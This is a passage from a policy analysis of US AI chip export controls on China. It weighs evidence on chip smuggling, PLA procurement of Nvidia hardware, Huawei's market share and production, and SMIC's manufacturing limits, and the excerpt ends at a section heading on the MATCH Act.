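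The same facts can support the opposite conclusion, that the controls do restrict China's supply. Buyers would not pay smugglers' prices if they could get enough hardware legally. Epoch notes that smuggled servers may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. At those prices, a Chinese company with $1 billion to spend gets only $500 million to $670 million worth of hardware, and Nvidia will not repair it.

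Smuggling also seems to rise when Washington tightens the rules. In the three months after the United States stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China, and gray-market demand appeared to fall when Washington reversed the decision in July. Heavy smuggling can therefore mean that enforcement is poor or that the legal limits leave Chinese buyers short of chips, and usually both are partly true.

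How much smuggling has weakened the controls depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without controls. Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents within its borders at the end of 2025, and would have had about 1.2 million without smuggling. If it would have had 6 million under free trade, smuggling has undone only about 14% of the reduction, and the controls have worked well despite it. If it would have had 2.2 million, smuggling has undone nearly 70%.

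The second baseline looks too low. Chinese companies were renting about a million H100-equivalents abroad, and without controls they would presumably have bought many of those chips for use at home. There is also some evidence against a very high baseline. According to Epoch, the six leading Chinese AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. That would limit what the smaller laboratories could afford, but it would hardly limit Alibaba or ByteDance.

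Whether the controls succeed also depends on whom they are meant to keep from getting chips. Diversion that undoes 14% of the reduction is tolerable if the aim is to keep China's total compute well below America's. But the controls could still fail to keep chips from a weapons laboratory, which might need only a few thousand and could get them from even the smallest amount of smuggling in Epoch's range.

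If the November rule works, smuggling may well increase for a while, because companies that lose access to rented chips will pay more for smuggled ones. A rise in seizures and indictments in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that the rule had failed. The rule would have failed if smuggled chips and new rentals in places it does not cover replaced most of the compute that Chinese companies had lost.

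## What the controls do to Chinese military AI

Military use of advanced chips was the first concern BIS named in the October 2022 rule. In May 2025 a research laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, asked suppliers for sixteen Nvidia H100s, a chip the controls bar from sale to China. McFaul and Bresnick cite the request in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* as one of hundreds for American-designed AI hardware. The request doesn't show whether the laboratory got the chips, whether it built anything useful with them, or whether the result would help China in a war.

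People use "military capability" for all three outcomes, but each needs different evidence. Delivery records or an inspection would show whether the PLA has American chips. An analyst judging the AI systems it fields would have to know which units have them and how well they work. Only a war would show their effect on the balance between the two sides, and even then it would be hard to separate the effect of AI from that of training, numbers and luck. Success on one outcome doesn't guarantee success on another. The PLA could lose access to Nvidia chips and field the same systems on Huawei's, or field worse systems and still win.

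### American chips in procurement records

The PLA publishes many of its smaller purchases so that companies can bid for them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has used these records for several studies. It could identify 97 AI chips in 24 contracts from 2020. American companies, including Nvidia and Intel, designed nearly all of them, and CSET found no orders for high-end AI chips from Huawei or any other Chinese designer. The PLA evidently preferred American chips when they were easy to get.

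*Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2024), by the data vendor Datenna, found no significant fall after October 2022 in the number of AI chips that PLA-linked organizations acquired. But some of the notices it studied were for neural processing units, a type of chip that Huawei makes, so these organizations could have switched from American chips to Chinese ones without the total changing much.

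WireScreen, another company that sells data on Chinese firms, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name a specific chip. The A100 appears in 177 records, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. These counts can include legal purchases, because Nvidia had sold the A100 for about two years before the ban and could sell the A800 in China for a year after it. The H100 reached the market only as the controls began, so its 58 records are better evidence of demand for banned chips.

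The title of WireScreen's announcement, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), is stronger than its evidence. The records don't show whether restricted chips reached the military, as The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* points out. In 2022, for example, Sitonholy, an Nvidia partner, won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply accelerators to the Cyberspace Force, the PLA branch responsible for hacking. Outsiders can't tell whether it delivered them. The Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernization, so officials presumably had evidence beyond the tenders.

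WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages among suppliers, which suggests the PLA does not always get what it asks for. John Costello, who wrote the report, concluded that the controls had raised the cost of acquisition at every stage without cutting the military off. He is probably right, but he gives no figure for the added cost.

Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in the argument, disputes that any of this matters. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military, "with millions to spare," and dismissed the idea that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs." That figure understates what the PLA has requested, since one laboratory alone wanted sixteen H100s. A military with plenty of equally good domestic chips would also have little reason to look for smuggled ones, although some laboratories may prefer Nvidia's software.

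The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, took the opposite view from Nvidia in its annual report of November 18, 2026. It said the PLA was seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons while Chinese processors continued to lag, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, adds that the controls keep the Chinese military behind. The procurement records are much stronger evidence that the PLA is seeking Nvidia chips than that the controls keep it behind.

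No public source gives a total for the American chips the PLA has received. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale from their documents. Larger figures in the press tend to combine different buyers. The commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) gives a combined figure of $10 billion for the restricted Nvidia chips held by Chinese companies and the Chinese military, so the military's share could be anywhere from almost nothing to most of it.

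### The AI systems the PLA buys and fields

Contract awards are better evidence than requests because the PLA has at least chosen a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 AI-related awards from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 awards with available prices total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. The average award would buy about 14 H100-equivalents at the price of the servers in the Supermicro smuggling case. The two-year total is less than 0.2% of the US Defense Department's estimate of China's military spending in 2024 alone.

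Awards rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. But the data leave out classified contracts, which probably include the largest programs, so neither the total nor the growth rate describes Chinese military AI as a whole.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) gives more detail about what the PLA wants, drawing on more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once at distances of over 200 miles. Others were for software to track objects underwater from sonar data, help choose targets in space, or produce deepfakes. Many of these projects would counter American strengths at sea and in orbit. None of the requests was for a major weapons system, and most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was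 experimenting more than equipping the whole force.

Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether any of the projects produced a working system. Other researchers would struggle to check the findings because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite individual documents.

Since early 2025, many procurement requests have named commercial language models. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, drafting documents, analyzing flight paths and comparing images, and another wanted one to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Open-weight models suit a military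 because it can run them on a network with no outside connection, without the developer's consent or knowledge.

The Defense Department's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2025), an annual report to Congress, describes the AI features that Chinese arms makers advertised in 2024 as either "aspirational" or modest and narrow. The drones on show that were still in development generally needed people to program their targets in advance or steer them remotely. The department also noted that limited access to high-performance chips had constrained China's AI sector in 2024.

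That assessment mostly predates the PLA's interest in DeepSeek. The report does cover language models, and a passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) lists coding for cyber operations, answering commanders' questions and tailoring propaganda as possible uses. It also says that links with civilian developers give the PLA "an opportunity" to adopt their advances. The public evidence through 2026 therefore shows that the PLA is trying out AI very widely, but not how much of it ordinary units rely on.

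### The balance in a war

Bresnick (2024) wrote in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* that it is hard to tell how far either the American or the Chinese military has got in developing and adopting AI. Comparing their prospects in a war is even harder, because China has not fought a major war since 1979 and analysts have to rely on exercises, documents and people who have met Chinese forces. In *Peace Disease*, a study of whether the PLA is ready for battle, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) drew on interviews with sailors, pilots and soldiers from the United States and several Asian countries. These interviewees can describe how a Chinese crew handles its ship, but they are unlikely to know which chips were used to train the software in a command post.

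Many other things could decide a war. The Defense Department's report describes a purge of senior Chinese officers and corruption that led to malfunctioning lids on missile silos. If an AI system found targets faster but the missiles did not launch, the outcome would not be due to the controls.

Probasco and colleagues warn that better American models do not mean the American military will adopt AI better than the PLA does. A seven-month-old model built into every command post may be more useful than a new one still in a trial.

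### Why a limit on national compute may miss military uses

Critics of the military test say it is badly matched to a control on a whole country's compute, because many military uses need very few chips. The laboratory that requested sixteen H100s, for example, wanted to use a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 32 billion in research on electromagnetic and infrared signatures. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model needs 140 gigabytes and fits in the memory of two H100s. That model was probably DeepSeek's retrained version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, in which case anyone could download it.

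The largest contract WireScreen documented was worth about $55 million, for a computing cluster for the National University of Defense Technology. Even if the university had spent it all on Nvidia servers at the price in the Supermicro case, it would have bought only about 3,100 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.1% of the compute that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use.

If the PLA needed 10,000 H100-equivalents for all its AI work, that would be about 0.4% of China's total, which ChinaTalk estimates at 2.8 million. If stricter controls halved that total, the PLA would need 0.7%. Beijing could easily set aside either amount, and the shortage would fall on online shops and chatbots. A limit on national compute constrains the military only if the military needs a large share of the total or the government makes it compete with commercial buyers.

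Some uses also work well on older hardware. The A100, which appears in more WireScreen records than any other chip, dates from 2020. In January 2024 a Cyberspace Force unit sought A100-class servers that could run hashcat, a password-guessing program that doesn't use AI. Even a few chips are useful for this, because each one adds guesses per second. The controls also don't apply to many older chips, including some that are good enough for the electronics in a missile or a small drone.

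Hypersonic missiles were among the weapons BIS mentioned in 2022. The Defense Department says China now has the world's leading arsenal of them and was still improving it in 2024. This fits the critics' argument but is weak evidence that the controls failed, because China had designed many of these missiles before the rule and might have made faster progress with better computers.

### Civilian suppliers, simulation and cyber attack

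Supporters of a national limit reply that BIS cannot tell military buyers from civilian ones. McFaul and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations with at least two AI contracts were companies that reported no state ownership, and the vast majority of these were not under US sanctions. An earlier CSET study of contracts from 2020 found that most of the PLA's 273 AI suppliers were private companies founded after 2010. CSET's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) describes reporting that Nvidia's own partners in China have supplied organizations linked to the military.

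University purchases best show how hard it is to tell civilian from military use. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the research group C4ADS found that Chinese universities and institutes bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips between July 2025 and January 2026. In one tender, Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to run a container terminal by remote control. The university has also supplied a ship design institute that belongs to a state arms maker. The chips may have been for the terminal, but an American official reading the application could not be sure and could not stop the university from using them for something else later.

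Military buyers can also rent computing time instead of buying chips. WireScreen describes a contract worth about $2.8 million under which the PLA's logistics force buys hours of computing time from Paratera, a commercial provider. The hardware stays in a civilian data center and the military sends its computing jobs there, so inspectors have no military shipment to find.

These cases are good evidence that chips will get past a ban on military buyers, but weaker evidence that a limit on the whole country works better. Most of the cases date from after October 2022, when China was already under such a limit, and a smuggler who can supply an internet company can also supply a military laboratory.

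Another reply is that simulation and planning can use far more compute than the published requests suggest. Suppose one run of a simulated battle occupies one chip for an hour, and planners want 10,000 runs with different choices. They need 1,000 chips to finish in ten hours, or 10,000 to finish in one. A national chip shortage would affect a military that relied on this kind of planning, or that ran thousands of AI agents on its own closed network.

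The open records contain little sign of demand on that scale. In July 2024, one PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer cluster with Nvidia V100 or A100 chips available. If these are ordinary processor cores, that equals about 1,100 cores running for a year, which a dozen or so modern servers could provide. Larger programs may well exist, and the PLA would have good reason to keep them out of public tenders.

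Cyber attack is the most serious difficulty for the critics, because a better civilian model can almost directly make a military more capable. McFaul and Bresnick observe that commercial laboratories, not the government, seem to build China's most capable models, and that the PLA then adopts them. A chip shortage that slows the laboratories should also slow the PLA. The PLA may need only a few chips to run the finished model, but a developer needs thousands to train it.

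There is some evidence for each step. In March 2025 a military unit in Anhui Province requested a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In November 2026 two House committees published a joint report with an annex on the Cyberspace Force and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited Zhipu's headquarters, most recently in August, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). What they discussed is not public.

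Zhipu's models are good enough for these visits to matter, since GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on CAISI's cyber tasks. But even Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2, was well behind the best American models at hacking, so Chinese military hackers using domestic models would have been at a real disadvantage in the summer of 2026.

The controls' share of that disadvantage is unknown. Zhipu reportedly trains on Huawei chips, so any effect on it would come largely through the controls on chipmaking equipment. If the controls delay Chinese models by only a few months, they delay the PLA's tools by about the same. Chinese hackers were also capable before these models existed. The Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns got into American infrastructure and telephone networks, and by 2024 state-linked hackers were using AI mainly to help with reconnaissance, deceptive messages and commands. Published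 tests compare only the models. A test for this outcome would compare what Chinese hackers can do against the same targets with the best Chinese model and with the best American one.

### A ban on military buyers or a limit on the whole country

People who think the military danger is narrow tend to prefer a ban on military end users. Under such a ban, BIS would let ordinary Chinese companies buy chips, refuse the PLA and its suppliers, and focus on inspections and the Entity List. American companies would keep most of their Chinese customers. Others consider every strong Chinese laboratory a potential military supplier and want to limit chip exports to the whole country. American Compass's *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* (2025) argues that any export of advanced AI chips to China must be understood as supporting its military.

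CSET had concluded from its study of the 97 chips that banning sales to particular buyers was probably not enough, but that an embargo on all chips would alienate allies and endanger the American chip industry. It proposed restricting high-end chips by their technical features, whoever the buyer was. BIS then adopted much the same approach in October 2022, so China as a whole lost access to the strongest chips but kept access to weaker ones.

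In 2020 the United States relied mainly on restricting particular buyers, and the PLA ordered American chips without much apparent difficulty. Since 2022 it has also restricted the whole country, and the PLA has kept seeking American chips but has met shortages and failed tenders. This rough comparison suggests that adding a national limit makes military purchases harder than a list of banned buyers does alone. The National University of Defense Technology, on the Entity List since 2015, was still able to award its $55 million contract to a distributor traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange. A defender of the narrower ban can fairly answer that Washington never assigned enough inspectors to enforce it.

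| Question | Answer that favors a ban on military buyers | Answer that favors a limit on the whole country | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much compute do military uses need? | A few thousand chips | A large share of China's total | Small requests, with classified programs missing |
| Where does the PLA get its AI? | Its own laboratories and known arms makers | Commercial companies that mostly serve civilians | State arms makers lead, but private suppliers and commercial models are common |
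| Can BIS identify military buyers? | Usually, with more inspectors | Rarely | Shell companies, universities and rented computing hide many of them |
| Do chip limits slow the models that the PLA adopts? | Hardly | By long enough to matter in a conflict | No reliable estimate |

If the PLA needs only a few thousand chips, smugglers could supply them under either policy, and the narrower ban's only advantage is that it costs American companies less. Someone who cares only about the military might conclude that chip controls are the wrong tool and that the money would be better spent defending networks and hiding ships from Chinese sensors.

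WireScreen could supply some of the missing evidence from records it already has, by publishing the share of tenders for Nvidia chips that failed each year from 2019 to 2025 and the price per chip in those that succeeded. A sharp rise in both after October 2022 would show that the national limit affects the military, while flat figures would support Nvidia's view that it hardly does. Evidence about deliveries and systems in service would probably have to come from governments. The House committees' report has a classified annex, so some officials may already know more than the tenders can show.

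## Huawei's market share and China's chip output

Huawei supplied about 28% of the AI chips that Chinese data centers received in the first half of 2026, up from about 20% in 2025. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, says the controls forced the company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls Huawei "evidence that the controls are working". Neither disputes that Huawei sells more than it used to, but Huang judges the controls by the customers Nvidia has lost, while McGuire judges them by the chips China still can't get.

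### How a share can rise while supply falls

A hypothetical country buys 1,000 AI chips a year, 100 of them from Huawei. After the United States restricts chip exports, the country can buy only 300 in total, and Huawei's share rises from 10% to 80%.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips sold | 1,000 | 300 | −70% |
| Huawei's share | 10% | 80% | 8 times as high |
| Huawei's chips | 100 | 240 | 2.4 times as many |
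| American chips | 900 | 60 | −93% |

US export controls have failed badly if their aim is to keep China dependent on American chips, since American companies have lost nearly all their sales there, but they have done well if the aim is to limit China's compute, because China gets 70% fewer chips. Huawei's market share rose from 10% to 80% mostly because the American chips are missing, so the rise makes Huawei's growth look much larger than it was.

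For someone worried about Huawei as a future competitor, the relevant figure is its sales of 240 chips, because sales bring in money for research. That figure has to be compared with what Huawei would have sold under free trade. If it would have sold 400 chips by then, the restrictions held it back, despite its 80% share.

### What the market figures count

Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He didn't say whether he meant share of chips or of revenue, and a high starting figure suits his argument. Most figures for later years come from IDC, a market research company that counts chips shipped. Bernstein, a brokerage firm, publishes rather different figures.

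| Period | Nvidia | Huawei | Chinese suppliers together | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | about 95% | | | Huang |
| 2025 | 55% | 20% | 41% | IDC |
| 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | | Bernstein |
| First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | at least 47% | IDC |
| All of 2026, forecast | about 8% | about 50% | | Bernstein |

IDC put total shipments of AI chips in China at about 4 million in 2025. Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, Huawei 812,000 and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head 265,000, The Decoder reported. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44% from a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

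These numbers imply a total of about 2 million chips for the half-year, the same as in an average half of 2025. So the Chinese market has not shrunk like the one in the example, at least by number of chips. IDC expects it to grow by 19% over the whole year, according to the investment firm AdValorem's *1-Quarter Shift* (2026). Compared with the 2025 average, Nvidia shipped about 420,000 fewer chips, Huawei about 170,000 more, and everyone else about 250,000 more. If Nvidia had kept up its 2025 sales and the others had still sold what they did, Huawei's share would have been about 24%. By this estimate, a little over half of Huawei's gain in share came from Nvidia's decline.

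A count of chips also ignores how powerful they are. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say which Nvidia products it counted, or whether they included the advanced B200 and B300. If all 678,000 Nvidia chips were H20s, they amounted to about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei would be far ahead with about 335,000, assuming its 572,000 chips matched the average power of its 2026 production. But if a quarter of the Nvidia chips were B200s, Nvidia would still lead, with about 500,000. Bernstein may also be measuring something other than the number of chips, such as revenue, which would explain why its figures show Nvidia falling so much faster.

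None of these figures measures dependence on American technology well. Sales in China leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and IDC may be missing many smuggled ones. When ChinaTalk counted both, Chinese-made chips came to only about a third of the total. Dependence also varies with how companies use the chips. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported that Chinese suppliers had passed half of the market while Nvidia kept its lead in training the strongest models. A Chinese laboratory that runs its models for users on Huawei chips but trains them on Nvidia chips still depends on Nvidia for its next model.

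### How many chips Huawei makes

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year. Miller, writing in AI Frontiers, compared this with the roughly 1 million weakened Nvidia chips that China had legally imported in 2024. The two supplies are closer in computing power than in number. If the imports were all H20s, they had the computing power of about 150,000 H100s, about the same as 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

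Lutnick's number was also far too low as a count of finished chips. People familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000, and Epoch AI now estimates that the company produced 800,000, which fits IDC's figure for shipments. McGuire had used 800,000 as his "very aggressive" case and found that Huawei would still produce only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia. His conclusion therefore still holds, although his central estimate of 400,000 was half of what Huawei seems to have made.

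But those 800,000 chips included foreign-made parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Each 910C contains two dies, so that was enough for almost 1.5 million chips. A teardown of the 910C found high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Lutnick's figure of 200,000 may be closer to what China could have produced from its own parts, though nobody has shown this.

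For 2026, Epoch AI estimates an output of 1.5 million chips, and breaks it down by the memory each type uses:

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | A slower type, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung and smuggled high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

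About a third of these chips rely on foreign high-bandwidth memory, and only 16% on Chinese memory. Half are 950PRs, which help Huawei work around the shortage of this memory. A model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which takes fast memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first step and is saving its scarce fast memory for the 950DT.

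Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's worldwide production. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. This comparison helps in judging whether Huawei could supply the world, but it can mislead about China because Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere. Chinese companies could use 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, and one year of Huawei production adds nearly a third to that total.

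### How good the chips are

By simple calculations, the Ascend 950 is half as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. It is also weaker than Huawei's own 910C. If the 2025 chips were all 910Cs, the number of chips Huawei produced grew by nearly 90% from 2025 to 2026, but their total computing power grew by only about 45%. The 950 is probably weaker because Huawei shrank its silicon dies when it came to rely more on SMIC, whose manufacturing process is less mature than TSMC's. Smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

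Some analysts told the Associated Press that the 950 series was roughly comparable to the H200 "by some measures". Memory is probably one of those measures. The 950DT's memory moves 4 terabytes a second, about the same as an H100's and half as much as that of Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI guesses that the 950DT will cost $20,000, half the price of a B300. If so, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar, but the B300 still does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar. A company that mainly uses chips to answer users' queries may therefore find Huawei's a decent substitute, while a laboratory that trains large models has much more reason to want Nvidia's.

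Huawei also links more chips together, with 384 in one of its systems compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This makes up for weak chips, but it uses many of them, and Huawei is already short of chips.

McGuire and Epoch AI both expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei then announced in September 2026 that the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, would arrive three quarters early (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). At the same event, it admitted that supply could not keep up. Somala and Bye took the faster schedule into account and still expect Huawei to be around four years behind in 2030.

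### The limits set by chipmaking tools and memory

Chipmakers use light to print circuits onto silicon, a process called lithography. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can print very fine lines in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and each costs more than $100 million. SMIC has none and uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which must print a layer several times to produce the same fine patterns. Each extra pass takes time and adds chances for error.

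SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. The TSMC process Nvidia uses for its newest chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030 and doubts China will have its own EUV machines before then.

For now, though, memory holds Huawei back more than SMIC does. In 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies that year but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The estimate for finished chips was too low, presumably because Huawei had more stockpiled or smuggled memory than outsiders knew. Downing (2026) reported in late November, in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping its own without naming a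 supplier.

In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up its stockpile of foreign parts in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's production in 2027 will therefore be much better evidence about the controls than its market share has been. If production stalls once the foreign parts are gone, the controls on memory and tools are working. If it keeps growing without large-scale smuggling, Chinese suppliers have replaced the foreign parts sooner than Epoch AI expects.

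### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, launched in August 2023 while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, was the first big public test of the controls on chipmaking. American restrictions had nearly destroyed Huawei's phone business, which sold 240 million phones in 2019 and at the start of 2023 hoped to sell 30 million. The new phone had a 7-nanometer chip made by SMIC. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* notes that the Trump administration had explicitly tried to stop the two companies from designing and making chips more advanced than 10 nanometers, and that the October 2022 rule was meant to push Chinese factories back to technology older than the 14-nanometer generation.

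By that standard the controls had failed, because SMIC had moved forward while Washington was trying to push it back. The phone is weaker evidence about the October 2022 rule in particular. SMIC had been working on the process since at least early 2020 and had sold simpler 7-nanometer chips for mining cryptocurrency by July 2022. It also didn't need EUV machines, as TSMC had shown by mass-producing 7-nanometer chips with DUV machines in 2018.

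The earlier rules also had a large loophole. From December 2020, BIS's default was to deny SMIC licenses only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips of 10 nanometers and below. Hardly any equipment fits that description, since factories can use most of the same machines for chips of 14 nanometers and above. Industry sources told CSIS that the reuse rate was sometimes higher than 90%. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department approved 188 licenses for sales to SMIC, worth nearly $42 billion. Jentleson's warning about false negatives applies here, because the results of a rule that lets the machines through give little evidence of what a tighter rule would do.

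Later events make the controls look more successful. Three years after the Mate 60 Pro's release, SMIC's best process is still in the 5-to-7-nanometer class. The phone showed that SMIC could reach that class without EUV machines, but not that it could move beyond it or make enough chips for China's data centers.

### Whether the controls caused Chinese self-reliance

Critics argue that the controls pushed China to build the chip industry it now has. That is true only if the controls made the Chinese want their own chips more, and the extra effort produced more chips than China would otherwise have made. There is good evidence for the first condition and much less for the second.

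China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. A government plan of 2006 called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A roadmap published in September 2015 set targets for Chinese chipmaking equipment, which CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists:

- half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometer processes to be Chinese before 2020
- 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometer processes to be Chinese before 2025
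- Chinese DUV machines of the advanced immersion type before 2025
- Chinese EUV machines before 2030

State money also came early, with Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, receiving $1.3 billion in 2021. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. If the controls had set off a boom, growth would probably have sped up. CSIS suggests that the later rules may have slowed the toolmakers by cutting off foreign parts and advice, but also that Chinese factories may have bought fewer local machines because they were hoarding foreign ones.

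China also came to dominate solar panels and became highly competitive in electric cars without American export controls to spur it on. These examples mainly show that controls are not necessary for Chinese success. Controls could still help China, and chipmaking equipment is far harder to build than a solar cell.

The critics' best evidence concerns the motives of Chinese leaders and companies. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, from American chips. Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point, and self-sufficiency in chips became a matter of national security as well as industrial policy. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC started a campaign to remove American products from its supply chain, which occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. No significant controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it feared future ones. An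 assessment that starts in October 2022 will therefore miss part of the controls' effect.

The controls also gave Chinese chip designers customers they would have struggled to win from Nvidia. Moore Threads, which makes graphics processors, increased its revenue by 147% in the first half of 2026 and says more than 800,000 developers use its software, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking* (2026) reports that chip companies took seven of the top ten places in a ranking of Chinese AI firms for 2025, and that the ranking's publisher, Rupert Hoogewerf, partly credited tighter American restrictions. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more in the first half of 2026 than a year before. Eric Xu of Huawei said export controls forced the company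 to build a domestic supply chain or risk becoming obsolete, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

Guaranteed customers are valuable to a young chip company because they pay for research and find the faults in its software. This may be the most lasting effect of the controls. But part of the demand comes from Beijing, which has pushed government agencies and companies to buy Chinese chips, as Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) describes. Beijing did so after several rounds of American controls, so one can attribute some of that pressure to the controls, though the 2015 targets suggest Beijing would have applied some of it anyway.

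More demand also doesn't produce more chips if the factories are already full. Huawei says it can't keep up with orders, and Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. While that lasts, extra customers raise prices and encourage investment, but Huawei's shipments are limited by how many chips SMIC and the memory makers produce.

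### What SMIC might have built

The main argument that the controls reduced Chinese output is Miller's estimate of what SMIC would have done with EUV machines. He thinks the Chinese government would have invested heavily in SMIC once it had the machines, and that Western companies would have invested less for fear of its low prices, as has happened with older types of chips. SMIC would then have passed Samsung and Intel. CXMT, China's main memory company, would also have found it easier to make high-bandwidth memory.

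The first step is fairly well supported. CSIS's industry sources said that ASML was ready to ship the machines and that SMIC planned to develop its process with European research laboratories, including IMEC in Belgium. The later steps are guesses. Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines but are far behind TSMC, so owning the machines does not make a company good at using them. Still, SMIC would not have needed to overtake Samsung to make far more AI chips than it does today.

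Miller's scenario leaves out that, without any controls, Huawei would probably have kept using TSMC. In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei were selling phones with 7-nanometer chips, and TSMC made the chips for both. With full access to TSMC, Huawei might by now be a much stronger competitor to Nvidia, in China and elsewhere, but SMIC would have lost one of its best customers. China would have had better Chinese-designed chips but less ability to manufacture them. Whether that counts as more or less self-reliance depends on whether self-reliance means designing chips or making them.

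The controls on chips and the controls on chipmaking tools also have opposite effects on Huawei's sales. Keeping Nvidia's chips out of China sends buyers to Huawei, while keeping the best tools out leaves Huawei with less to sell them. Miller argues that the restrictions on tools are the reason Chinese companies still want American chips in large numbers. So an official who wants China to depend on American technology has good reason to support the controls on tools and oppose those on chips, while an official who wants to limit China's compute can support both.

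The evidence suggests that the controls have so far reduced the number of AI chips China makes, because tools and memory limit output more than demand does. But if the money Chinese companies now spend on Huawei and its suppliers pays for a working EUV machine in the 2030s, the controls could eventually increase Chinese output.

### The MATCH Act

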